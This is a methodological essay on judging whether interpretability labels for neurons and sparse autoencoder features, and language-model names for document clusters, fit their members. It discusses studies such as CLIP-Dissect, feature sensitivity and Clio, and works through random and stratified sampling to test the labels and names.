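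*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels a neuron with one of 20,000 common English words, using a model that scores how well a word fits an image. It considers only the 100 images that activate the neuron most. Two evaluators judged whether the labels matched each neuron's top ten images and gave them an average score of 65.5%, but this score doesn't measure whether the labels fit the neuron's other images.

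Oikarinen and Weng drew random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of each neuron's activation ranking, for the neurons that seemed easiest to interpret. The labels mostly fitted the images from the top 0.1%. Images from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things, only slightly related to the label, although labels for simple properties such as colours fitted better.

Part of this drop is unavoidable. In a collection with 50 images of each of 1,000 classes, a perfect detector of one class would run out of correct images after the top 0.1%. The rest of the top 1% would be images of other classes, perhaps with activations close to zero. Whether those images count as members of the neuron's cluster that differ from the top examples depends on where the cluster's boundary is drawn, and a percentage of the collection is an arbitrary boundary.

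### Automated labelling

Nobody can label hundreds of thousands of features by hand, so researchers use language models. According to Paulo and colleagues, one of the most successful early attempts was in 2023, when researchers had GPT-4 explain the neurons of the older GPT-2. Paulo and colleagues' own procedure costs about $200 per million features. It runs 10 million tokens of text through the model and chooses 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature. A language model receives these excerpts, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short label.

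The procedure then tests the label on new excerpts. In detection, a language model reads the label and decides which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the excerpts have certain tokens marked, and the model decides whether the feature activates on those tokens. Half of the test excerpts activate the feature, and these come in equal numbers from each tenth of its activation range, including the weakest.

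This let Paulo and colleagues compare different ways of choosing the 40 excerpts for more than 500 features. They also used a third test, which needs less compute and measures how similar the excerpts are to the label. The table gives median scores, and random labels score 0.51 on all three tests.

| Excerpts behind the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
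| Random activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Excerpts from the whole range gave better labels on the first two tests but worse ones on the third. All the differences are small compared with those between features, since the middle half of the fuzzing scores for labels from the strongest activations ran from 0.64 to 0.83. The choice of excerpts matters more for weak activations. Labels from the top examples were better at rejecting excerpts that didn't activate the feature, but their accuracy fell faster as activations weakened, which a test using only strong activations would not have shown.

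For some features, the choice of examples makes a large difference. The language model's label for one feature, based on its strongest activations, was about buffers, things that separate or protect. Excerpts from the whole range of activations showed that the feature was also active for "buff" and for Buffy, the television character. The broader label raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. Another feature was active in descriptions of food, often leftovers, and the label from its top examples scored 0.89. The label from random excerpts was a vague description of prepositions and articles, and it scored 0.54.

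The food example shows that a more representative sample doesn't always give a better label. Weak activations may be noise, or may share nothing that a short phrase could express. Broad labels also risk covering many similar examples that don't belong to the cluster.

A better reader wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Labels that people wrote for 100 features scored 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, about the same as the language model's. Showing the language model 60 excerpts instead of 40 didn't help either. The type of unit mattered much more. Labels for neurons in the same model scored at most 0.62 on fuzzing and 0.59 on detection, even when the researchers counted only the most active neurons for each token.

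These tests can overstate how well a label excludes texts. Suppose a feature is active in one excerpt in a thousand, and its label fits 90% of the active excerpts and 1% of the others. In a test with equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts, about 99% of the excerpts that fit the label would activate the feature. But among a million ordinary excerpts, the label would fit 900 active ones and 9,990 inactive ones, so only about 8% of those that fit would activate it. Randomly chosen inactive excerpts are also easy to reject, because they seldom contain words related to the label.

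Many researchers now look at examples with both strong and weak activations. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters inspected each feature's top 20 examples along with random examples from lower in the activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) bases its labels on up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the range. It also tests the labels on texts that activate a similar feature but not the labeled one, which are harder to reject than random texts.

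*SAGE* (2025) describes a language-model agent that proposes several explanations for a feature, tests them on the autoencoder and revises them, because a single attempt often fails to capture features with more than one pattern. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses no examples and translates the direction $d_i$ directly into words.

A label's score can also depend on which examples the researchers draw. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* repeated the detection test with different text collections and different random draws, and measured the share of variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. A share below 0.5 counts as poor. For the two language models in the study, the shares were 0.15 and 0.41 across collections, and 0.18 and 0.07 across draws from the same collection. Average scores hardly changed, so averages alone don't reveal the problem.

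Some features may really be specific to one kind of text, such as computer code, but scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text. The wording of the labels stayed similar throughout, so features may be less prone than BERT's neurons to the complete changes of meaning that Bolukbasi and colleagues found. However, two similar labels can still differ in how well they predict activations.

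### Texts that fit the pattern but don't activate the feature

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts to find ones that resemble a feature's top examples but don't activate it. They showed the model 15 excerpts that activate the feature, ten of them top-ranked, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. For a feature whose top examples are about watermelons, the model might write about a watermelon-eating competition. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

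The method doesn't use a label. If it did, a low score could mean either that the feature misses relevant texts or that the label is too broad.

Tian and colleagues tested 2,061 of an autoencoder's roughly one million features. Of those tested, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that a language model given a feature's label could predict very well which texts activate it. Most of these also did well on sensitivity, but 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth.

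Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so some of the low scores could be due to chance. The average sensitivity for autoencoders of this size was 0.85 to 0.87. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.85, about 13 would by chance be active on five or fewer of ten independent texts, and practically none on two or fewer. So most of the 82 cases, and nearly all of the 23, are probably real.

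Annotators checked whether the new texts had failed to activate a feature because they were too different from its real examples. They compared 62 of the failed texts with the real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the examples and only one as unrelated. Of the real examples mixed in as a control, they rated 83% as indistinguishable. The annotators were members of the research team and the sample was small, but the result suggests that an ordinary reader of the top examples would also expect most of these texts to activate the feature.

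The true share of unreliable features could be higher or lower than 6%. The researchers left out features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often became inactive when an excerpt was shortened. These rules excluded 79% of the features in the largest autoencoders, so the results apply mainly to common features that don't need much context.

Sensitivity matters most when somebody uses a feature as a detector. If a feature's top examples are all harmful requests, a developer might rely on it to catch harmful requests in general. Tian and colleagues point out that examples alone can't justify this, because the feature could be active on only some harmful requests.

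### Absorption and crowded cutoffs

The way researchers train autoencoders can make features miss relevant texts. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in place of a general one. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains it with India and Asia. A text about India is also about Asia, so it should activate both features. But training rewards the autoencoder for using as few features as possible. If the direction $d_i$ of the India feature already includes the direction for Asia, the India feature alone is enough. The Asia feature then activates only on texts about Asia that are not about India.

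Researchers often measure absorption with spelling tasks, because they know the right answers. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise a token's first letter from the model's internal state, and identify the features that best detect that letter. They then look for tokens that the probe gets right but these features miss. If another feature is active on one of those tokens and points in a similar direction to the probe, they count the token as absorbed.

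Absorption can also be partial. In simulations with known features, *A is for Absorption* (2024) found cases where the general feature stayed active, but only very weakly. Absorption could therefore distort how texts are ranked as well as which texts activate the feature. Texts about India would sink to the bottom of the Asia feature's list, and the top examples would come from countries without a feature of their own. A reader couldn't tell from those examples that the Asia feature was only weakly active on texts about India.

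*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) argues that specific features overlap with general ones rather than being contained in them. In its tests, almost none of the features that absorbed tokens were active only where the general feature was. One feature for tokens that start with "s" missed 23% of them, and 24% of the tokens that activated it did not start with "s". Each absorbing feature took only about 1% of the tokens that the general feature missed, so examining one absorbing feature would reveal few of those tokens.

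In the common TopK design, features also compete directly. The autoencoder scores every feature, keeps only the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features active on a text stay active on a paraphrase of it. They trained small autoencoders on GPT-2 and grouped the features by how often they were active, with "rare" features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs.

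Rare features survived rewording 65.0% of the time in the smallest autoencoder and 58.5% of the time in one with four times as many features and a $k$ four times as high. Common features survived at least 95% of the time in both. When the researchers varied the two settings separately, the number of features made little difference, but raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the survival rate of rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though it made the reconstruction more accurate.

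Huang and colleagues attribute this to crowding at the cutoff. When $k$ is high, the last features kept and the first dropped have almost equal scores, so a small change in wording can swap them. In one case, a feature ranked last of the 128 that the autoencoder kept, 0.022 above the cutoff, and fell to 155th after rewording. Features closest to the cutoff disappeared 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. A feature's top examples have its highest scores, so they usually lie well above the cutoff, where the feature is most reliable.

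Adding a training penalty that keeps active features above their closest competitors raised the survival rate of rare features on new texts from 46.7% to 55.5%. The penalty also helped slightly on the Qwen model but not on Gemma.

These results don't fit easily with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that features were less sensitive in larger autoencoders and more sensitive when more of them could be active. The two teams measured different things. Tian and colleagues averaged over all the features that passed their filters and used newly written texts, while Huang and colleagues found the decline in rare features and used rewordings. Huang and colleagues also averaged all the tokens of a text before measuring, which researchers don't normally do when reading features. Some features also respond to wording rather than meaning, so rewording a text should switch them off.

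### Whether strong activations matter most

One defence of top-activating examples is that weak activations hardly affect what the model does. Each feature contributes its activation times its decoder direction, $f_i\, d_i$, to the autoencoder's reconstruction, so an activation of 10 shifts the reconstruction ten times as far as an activation of 1. On this view, the top examples show the feature where it has the most effect, and the dissimilar examples further down the ranking are mostly noise.

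Oikarinen and Weng provide some support for this. They tested several ways of labelling a classifier's output neurons, whose correct labels are the class names. A method that gave weight to a neuron's activations on all images labelled only 10% of the neurons correctly, averaged over several image collections. Their preferred method, which uses only the top 100 images, labelled 77% correctly. But output neurons are an easy case, because training makes them respond most strongly to their own class. Nothing guarantees this for a unit in the middle of a network, and Oikarinen and Weng suggest that some neurons may do different things at different levels of activation. The method that did badly also counted images that didn't activate the neuron at all, so its poor result doesn't show that weak activations are useless.

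Weak activations can also matter because there are so many of them. If a feature has an activation of 10 on 10 texts and of 1 on 1,000 others, the strong activations add up to 100 and the weak ones to 1,000. These sums don't show whether the weak activations change the model's output, because that depends on what the rest of the network does with them.

A direct test would be to remove the weak activations of many features, then the strong ones, and compare how much the model's output changes. None of these studies did that, but Paulo and colleagues artificially increased features' activations and examined the effect on the output. One feature made the model produce words connected with reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple description. On average, a feature's effects on the output were slightly easier to describe when its activating texts were harder to label. We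 may therefore learn little about a feature's effect on behaviour even from an accurate description of the inputs that activate it strongly.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets two conditions for saying that a unit represents a concept. The unit must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the unit must change the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. Freiesleben concludes that individual units often meet the first condition only weakly and don't meet the second. Top-activating examples provide at most partial evidence that a unit meets the first condition and no evidence that it meets the second.

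Someone who accepts the defence could ignore activations below a chosen level, so that the top examples better represent the smaller cluster that remains. But this would exclude relevant texts with weak activations, even though they resemble the cluster's members. Texts about India that still activate the Asia feature weakly would be among them. A developer who used such a cutoff on a feature for harmful requests would miss the requests that activate it weakly, which may be just as harmful as the others.

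## Naming a cluster from its members and testing the name

Language models name clusters of documents much as they label features. Readers often have thousands of clusters to look through and may never open a document, so they depend on the name even more than someone with a list of examples does. If the model based the name on unrepresentative members, these readers don't see the documents that might have made them doubt it.

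### From documents to a name

Most systems turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and use a clustering algorithm to group documents whose embeddings are close together. Reading every document in a large cluster is impractical, so the system gives some of them to a language model, which writes a short name for the cluster. BERTopic uses four documents by default, while other systems use 30 or more.

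*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, with which Anthropic studies how people use its assistant Claude. A language model first summarises each conversation in a sentence or two, leaving out private details. The k-means algorithm then groups the summaries by assigning each one to the nearest centre, moving each centre to the average of its group, and repeating both steps. Because the conversations are private, most employees see only the names and descriptions of the resulting clusters, but a few authorised employees can open the conversations behind a suspicious cluster. They found a network of automated accounts through a cluster of requests for search-engine keywords, and Anthropic banned the accounts.

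Names can also affect the clusters themselves. *TopicMerge* (Raffel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first splits a collection into 80 small clusters and names each one. A language model then uses only the names and descriptions, not the documents, to choose which clusters to merge into broader topics. A name that describes only part of a cluster can therefore lead to a bad merge.

### Ways of picking the members

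The simplest way to choose examples for naming a cluster is to take the members nearest its centre. They tend to be free of oddities, so it is easy to write a clear, specific name from them. Barron (2025), in *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning*, ranks candidate names by their closeness to the centre and keeps the most central document for display. The name and the document will then probably agree, even if neither fits the outer members.

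Some systems rank members by a different score. In one method compared in *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026), a language model selects the most relevant papers in each cluster and describes the cluster from those alone. In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025), Murray, Ni and colleagues clustered 15,000 papers from each of four fields and had a language model name the clusters from distinctive terms, common journals and the titles of the three most-cited papers.

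When the model received only the titles, the names changed most and its first attempts were more often too vague. Murray and colleagues found that most of the vague names came from titles that didn't represent the cluster. In one cancer-research cluster, the most-cited papers contained none of the heart-related terms common in the rest. This is good evidence that a poor selection leads to a poor name. But papers can be highly cited without being central, and the experiment had no random sample of titles for comparison, so it provides little evidence about picking members near the centre.

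A random sample reproduces the cluster's proportions on average, but a small sample can easily miss the less common kinds of member. If a tenth of the members are of a different kind, a random sample of four misses all of them 66% of the time, and a sample of 50 misses them 0.5% of the time. If a kind makes up 1% of the cluster, a sample of 50 misses it about 61% of the time. That may not matter for a short name, which has to leave out rare kinds anyway.

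Raffel and colleagues instead use farthest-point sampling, which starts with one document and repeatedly adds the one farthest from all those already chosen. They take 32 documents per cluster, arguing that documents near the centre might over-represent the core theme. In the earlier cluster with six members between 1.0 and 1.5, three between 5.0 and 5.2, and one at 9.0, sampling that starts at 1.3 adds 9.0 next, then 5.1 or 5.2. Choosing the three members nearest the average of 3.18 would give 1.5, 1.4 and 5.0, leaving out 9.0. Farthest-point sampling includes 9.0 but gives it as much weight as the group of six.

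How much this matters depends on the size of the cluster. One collection in the study contains 8,024 summaries of bills from the US Congress, or about 100 per starting cluster, so the 32 documents the model reads make up roughly a third of an average cluster. In a cluster of 10,000, the 32 most scattered documents could nearly all be oddities. Raffel and colleagues instruct the model to look for themes that the examples share, which should help. Their reason for spreading out the examples is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing farthest-point sampling with random or central sampling. Their experiments varied the number of starting clusters and the information available to the model when it decided on merges.

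Choosing examples carefully also can't make up for a mixed cluster. In the collection of bills, only 72% of the documents belonged to the most common human-assigned category in their starting cluster, compared with 88% in a second collection, of Wikipedia articles. A name that described only the most common category would be wrong for more than a quarter of the bills.

### Adding items from outside the cluster

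A model given only a cluster's members can't determine which of their shared features distinguish the cluster from others. Suppose every example is a request to fix Python code. The name "help with Python" would fit them all, but "fix Python code" is better if a neighbouring cluster contains requests to write new Python code.

Clio gives the model 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries from other clusters that are closest to its centre. The model has to write a name of at most ten words that reflects most of the members and distinguishes them from the outsiders. The name has to reflect most of the members because the feature that best separates two clusters may be one that only some members have.

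Tamkin and colleagues reviewed by hand 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. The names were accurate for 99% of the clusters from ordinary conversations and 96% of those from conversations that safety systems had flagged. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. Many of these were borderline, such as a request to analyse a stock in a cluster named "analyze business case studies". When reviewers rejected a name for a flagged cluster, the usual reason was that it described the type of harm too generally.

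Of the studies discussed here, this one provides the strongest evidence that a language model can name clusters accurately from a sample. The review covered only one way of picking examples, so it doesn't show how much the random sampling or the outside items contributed. Clio also divides conversations into thousands of narrow clusters, which are easier to name than broad ones. A few clusters could be much worse than the 3% average. Tamkin and colleagues warn that a name may not describe all the members of a cluster or may overemphasise some topics.

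### Good clusters with bad names

*Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2025) compares different ways of picking the members used to summarise a cluster. The method is a version of k-means in which a language model occasionally reads some members of each cluster and writes a summary. The embedding of that summary replaces the average as the cluster's centre, and the algorithm then continues as usual.

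In the comparison, the model read ten members per cluster. One rule, called k-means++, picks members at random but favours those far from the ones it already has. The others took random members, those closest to the centre, or those farthest from it. Accuracy is the share of texts that end up in the right group according to human labels:

| Members that the model read | Banking questions | Emotions in social media posts | Average over five tests |
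|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out (k-means++) | 67.3% | 23.1% | 57.0% |
| Random | 66.2% | 23.4% | 57.2% |
| Closest to the centre | 67.2% | 22.9% | 57.0% |
| Farthest from the centre | 66.4% | 22.6% | 56.8% |
| None (ordinary k-means) | 66.2% | 20.7% | 55.3% |

The four ways of picking members gave almost the same accuracy, and most of the differences were within the normal variation between repeated runs. The experiment measured the accuracy of the clusters, not the names, so it gives little evidence about whether it matters which members a model reads before naming a cluster. Ordinary k-means, which uses no summaries, was only about two points less accurate on average, so even a large difference in the quality of the summaries could have had little effect on accuracy. The algorithm also used summaries in just one of its 120 rounds, and Diaz-Rodriguez points out that a poor summary leads back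 towards an ordinary k-means result.

A summary can work well as a cluster centre and still mislead a reader. In one of the paper's examples, users complain that an app keeps crashing, and the model's summary adds that this happens on Android, which the complaints don't support. The summary's embedding is probably still close to those of the complaints, so the algorithm would assign them to the right cluster. But a developer who read the summary might look for the fault only in the Android version. In another example, the model summarised questions about changing a delivery address as questions about tracking orders.

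To find out which way of picking examples gives the most accurate names, researchers would have to keep the clusters fixed, name them from each kind of sample, and test all the names on the same new items. Paulo and colleagues did something similar for language model features, but none of the studies of document clusters described here made this comparison.

### Testing a name on the members

A cluster's name should be tested on items that the model didn't read when it wrote the name. Murray and colleagues showed annotators a cluster's top papers and most common journals and asked which of four names belonged to it. The annotators, who were members of the research team, were right for 78% to 90% of the clusters, depending on the field, compared with 25% for guessing. But the model had used the same papers and journals to write the names. The test therefore shows that the annotators could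 recognise the names from that information, but not that the names fitted the other papers in the cluster.

Suppose that a cluster has 10,000 members, ranked by their membership scores, and that the name fits some parts of the ranking better than others:

| Part of the ranking | Members | Share that fits the name | Members that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Middle | 6,000 | 70% | 4,200 |
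| Lowest scores | 3,000 | 30% | 900 |
| Whole cluster | 10,000 | 61% | 6,100 |

The name doesn't fit 3,900 of the cluster's members, but it fits all of the top twenty, so a person who checks those twenty may conclude that it fits the whole cluster.

A random sample of twenty would almost certainly reveal the problem. It would contain about eight misfits on average, and only about one such sample in 20,000 would contain none.

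If a random sample of twenty does contain no misfits, it limits how many there can be in the whole cluster. When a share $q$ of the members are misfits, the chance of drawing twenty that all fit is approximately $(1-q)^{20}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

If more than about 14% of the members were misfits, at least 95% of random samples of this size would include at least one. The person can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at most about 14% of the members are misfits, which in this cluster could still be almost 1,400. The limit falls to about 6% for a sample of 50 without misfits and 3% for a sample of 100.

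The calculation depends on every member having the same chance of being in the sample. The top twenty are selected by rank, so whether they fit the name doesn't show whether the other 9,980 do. If all twenty fit, then at least twenty of the 10,000 members fit, but up to 99.8% might not.

Checking more of the top members doesn't solve this. In this example, the first 1,000 all fit, so someone could read 1,000 documents without finding a misfit. A random sample from the top 1,000 would give a valid limit, but only for those 1,000. If items with lower scores fit the name less often, as they do here, checking only the top of the ranking always overstates how well the name fits the whole cluster.

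### Sampling each part of the ranking

A tester who also wants to know where the name fails can draw a separate random sample from each part of the ranking. The estimate for the whole cluster then has to give each part its proper weight:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\, \hat{p}_h$$

where $N_h$ is the number of members in part $h$, $N$ is the number in the whole cluster, and $\hat{p}_h$ is the share of the sample from part $h$ that fits. With twenty items from each part, the tester might find that 20, 14 and 6 of them fit. The weighted estimate is

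$$0.1 \times 1.00 + 0.6 \times 0.70 + 0.3 \times 0.30 = 0.61$$

Simply counting the items would give 40 out of 60, or 67%, because the small top part contributes as many items as the much larger middle part.

Dividing the ranking like this makes the overall estimate only slightly more precise. For 100 items, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points with an ordinary random sample and 4.3 if each part contributes in proportion to its size. The results for the separate parts are more useful because they show that the name is reliable for the highest-scoring members and mostly wrong for the lowest-scoring ones. The developer could therefore split off the lower part or find a broader name.

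### Looking for the name outside the cluster

A vague name can pass the test on members. In another of Diaz-Rodriguez's examples, customers ask a bank to block lost or stolen cards, and the model summarises their messages as "Questions about using the banking service." This fits every message in the cluster, but it also fits many messages outside it. A name that is too narrow leaves out some members. "Questions about booking train tickets", for example, doesn't cover a customer in the same cluster who wants to cancel a ticket and get a refund.

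The second test therefore looks for items outside the cluster that fit the name. Suppose that the cluster of 10,000 comes from a collection of a million documents, and that the name fits 1% of the documents outside the cluster:

| | Fits the name | Doesn't fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the cluster | 6,100 | 3,900 | 10,000 |
| Outside the cluster | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |

The name fits 16,000 documents, and only 38% of them are in the cluster. This matters when people use a cluster's size to estimate how common something is. Someone who took this cluster's size, 10,000, as the number of documents on that subject would underestimate it by more than a third. Tamkin and colleagues warn of a related problem when they compare how often clusters occur in different languages. Several clusters may describe the same behaviour, so a similar cluster could show a different pattern.

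Random sampling is less efficient outside the cluster, because documents that fit the name are rare there. A random sample of twenty outside documents would have an 82% chance of containing none that fit. Even if a tester read 300 and found none, the collection could still contain about 9,800 fitting documents outside the cluster, almost as many as the cluster has members.

Testers can find documents outside the cluster that fit its name faster by looking where they are likely to be, such as among the nearest non-members, in clusters with similar names, or in keyword search results. A few clear cases are enough to show that the name is too broad or that the cluster misses relevant documents. Estimating how common such documents are also requires a random sample, because the results of a targeted search, like the top twenty members of a cluster, aren't representative. The 50 nearest non-members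 that Clio shows the model aren't a fair test of the name, because the model wrote the name to exclude them.

Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering*, used one test to detect both names that were too narrow and names that were too broad. They divided short biographies of Twitter users into between 2 and 50 clusters and had a language model name them. A model then received 1,000 random biographies, one at a time, and assigned each to a cluster using only the list of names. It would place some of a cluster's members elsewhere if the cluster's name was too narrow, and would include members of other clusters if the name was too broad.

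Accuracy fell as the number of clusters grew. Some of this drop was inevitable, because random guessing is right half the time with two clusters and 2% of the time with 50. The model tended to succeed when a biography was much more similar to its own cluster's name than to any other name. But it had to choose one of the names, so it could assign a biography correctly even if that cluster's name described it badly, as long as the others were worse. Testing directly whether a name fits would require letting the model answer that none of them do.

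Even an accurate name can be of little use. Miller and Alexander imagine a cluster of automated posts that all read "Check the weather app." It is easy to name, but the name reveals almost nothing about the collection except that it contains automated accounts.

### Changing the members to fit the name

Some systems reassign misfits. In *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026), a language model first finalizes a list of names and then assigns every text to the one that fits best. *RAILS* (2026) determines names and membership together. For each document, the model chooses an existing name, creates a new one, or marks the document as noise if it has no real content.

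This is sensible for someone who only wants to organise a collection. The names should fit better than before, although a model that has to choose from a fixed list will still place some texts under a name that barely suits them. But the approach doesn't help explain a cluster that already matters for other reasons. If a bank's software sends all the messages in one cluster to the fraud department, a new set of clusters with better names won't show which messages the department receives.

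### What a display of examples should disclose

A display of examples should first state how they were selected. Twenty random members of a cluster support very different conclusions from the twenty highest-scoring members, even if the two lists look alike. If a language model wrote the cluster's name from the same examples, the display should state that too, because those examples would then be expected to fit the name.

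It should also state which part of the score range the examples come from. If the twenty examples score between 0.97 and 0.99 and half of the members score below 0.60, readers can see that the list leaves out most of the range. The rank is useful too, because the highest scores can be almost identical.

Finally, readers need to know how large the cluster is. If the top twenty members fit the name and the cluster has 25 members, at most five (20%) can be misfits. If the cluster has 10,000 members, as many as 9,980 (99.8%) can be.

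These facts could fit into a short caption:

The 20 highest-scoring of the cluster's 10,000 members (the top 0.2%) have scores from 0.97 to 0.99, while the cluster's median score is 0.60. In a separate random sample of 100 members, 61 fitted the name.

The last sentence of the caption may be the most important, because readers may still take "highest-scoring" to mean typical, but they can easily understand that 39 out of 100 members didn't fit. With a sample of this size, the estimated share of members that fit is between about 51% and 71%. Developers can also publish such a result when they can't show any examples. Most of Clio's users can't read the conversations in a cluster, but an authorised reviewer could check a random sample and put the result next to the name.
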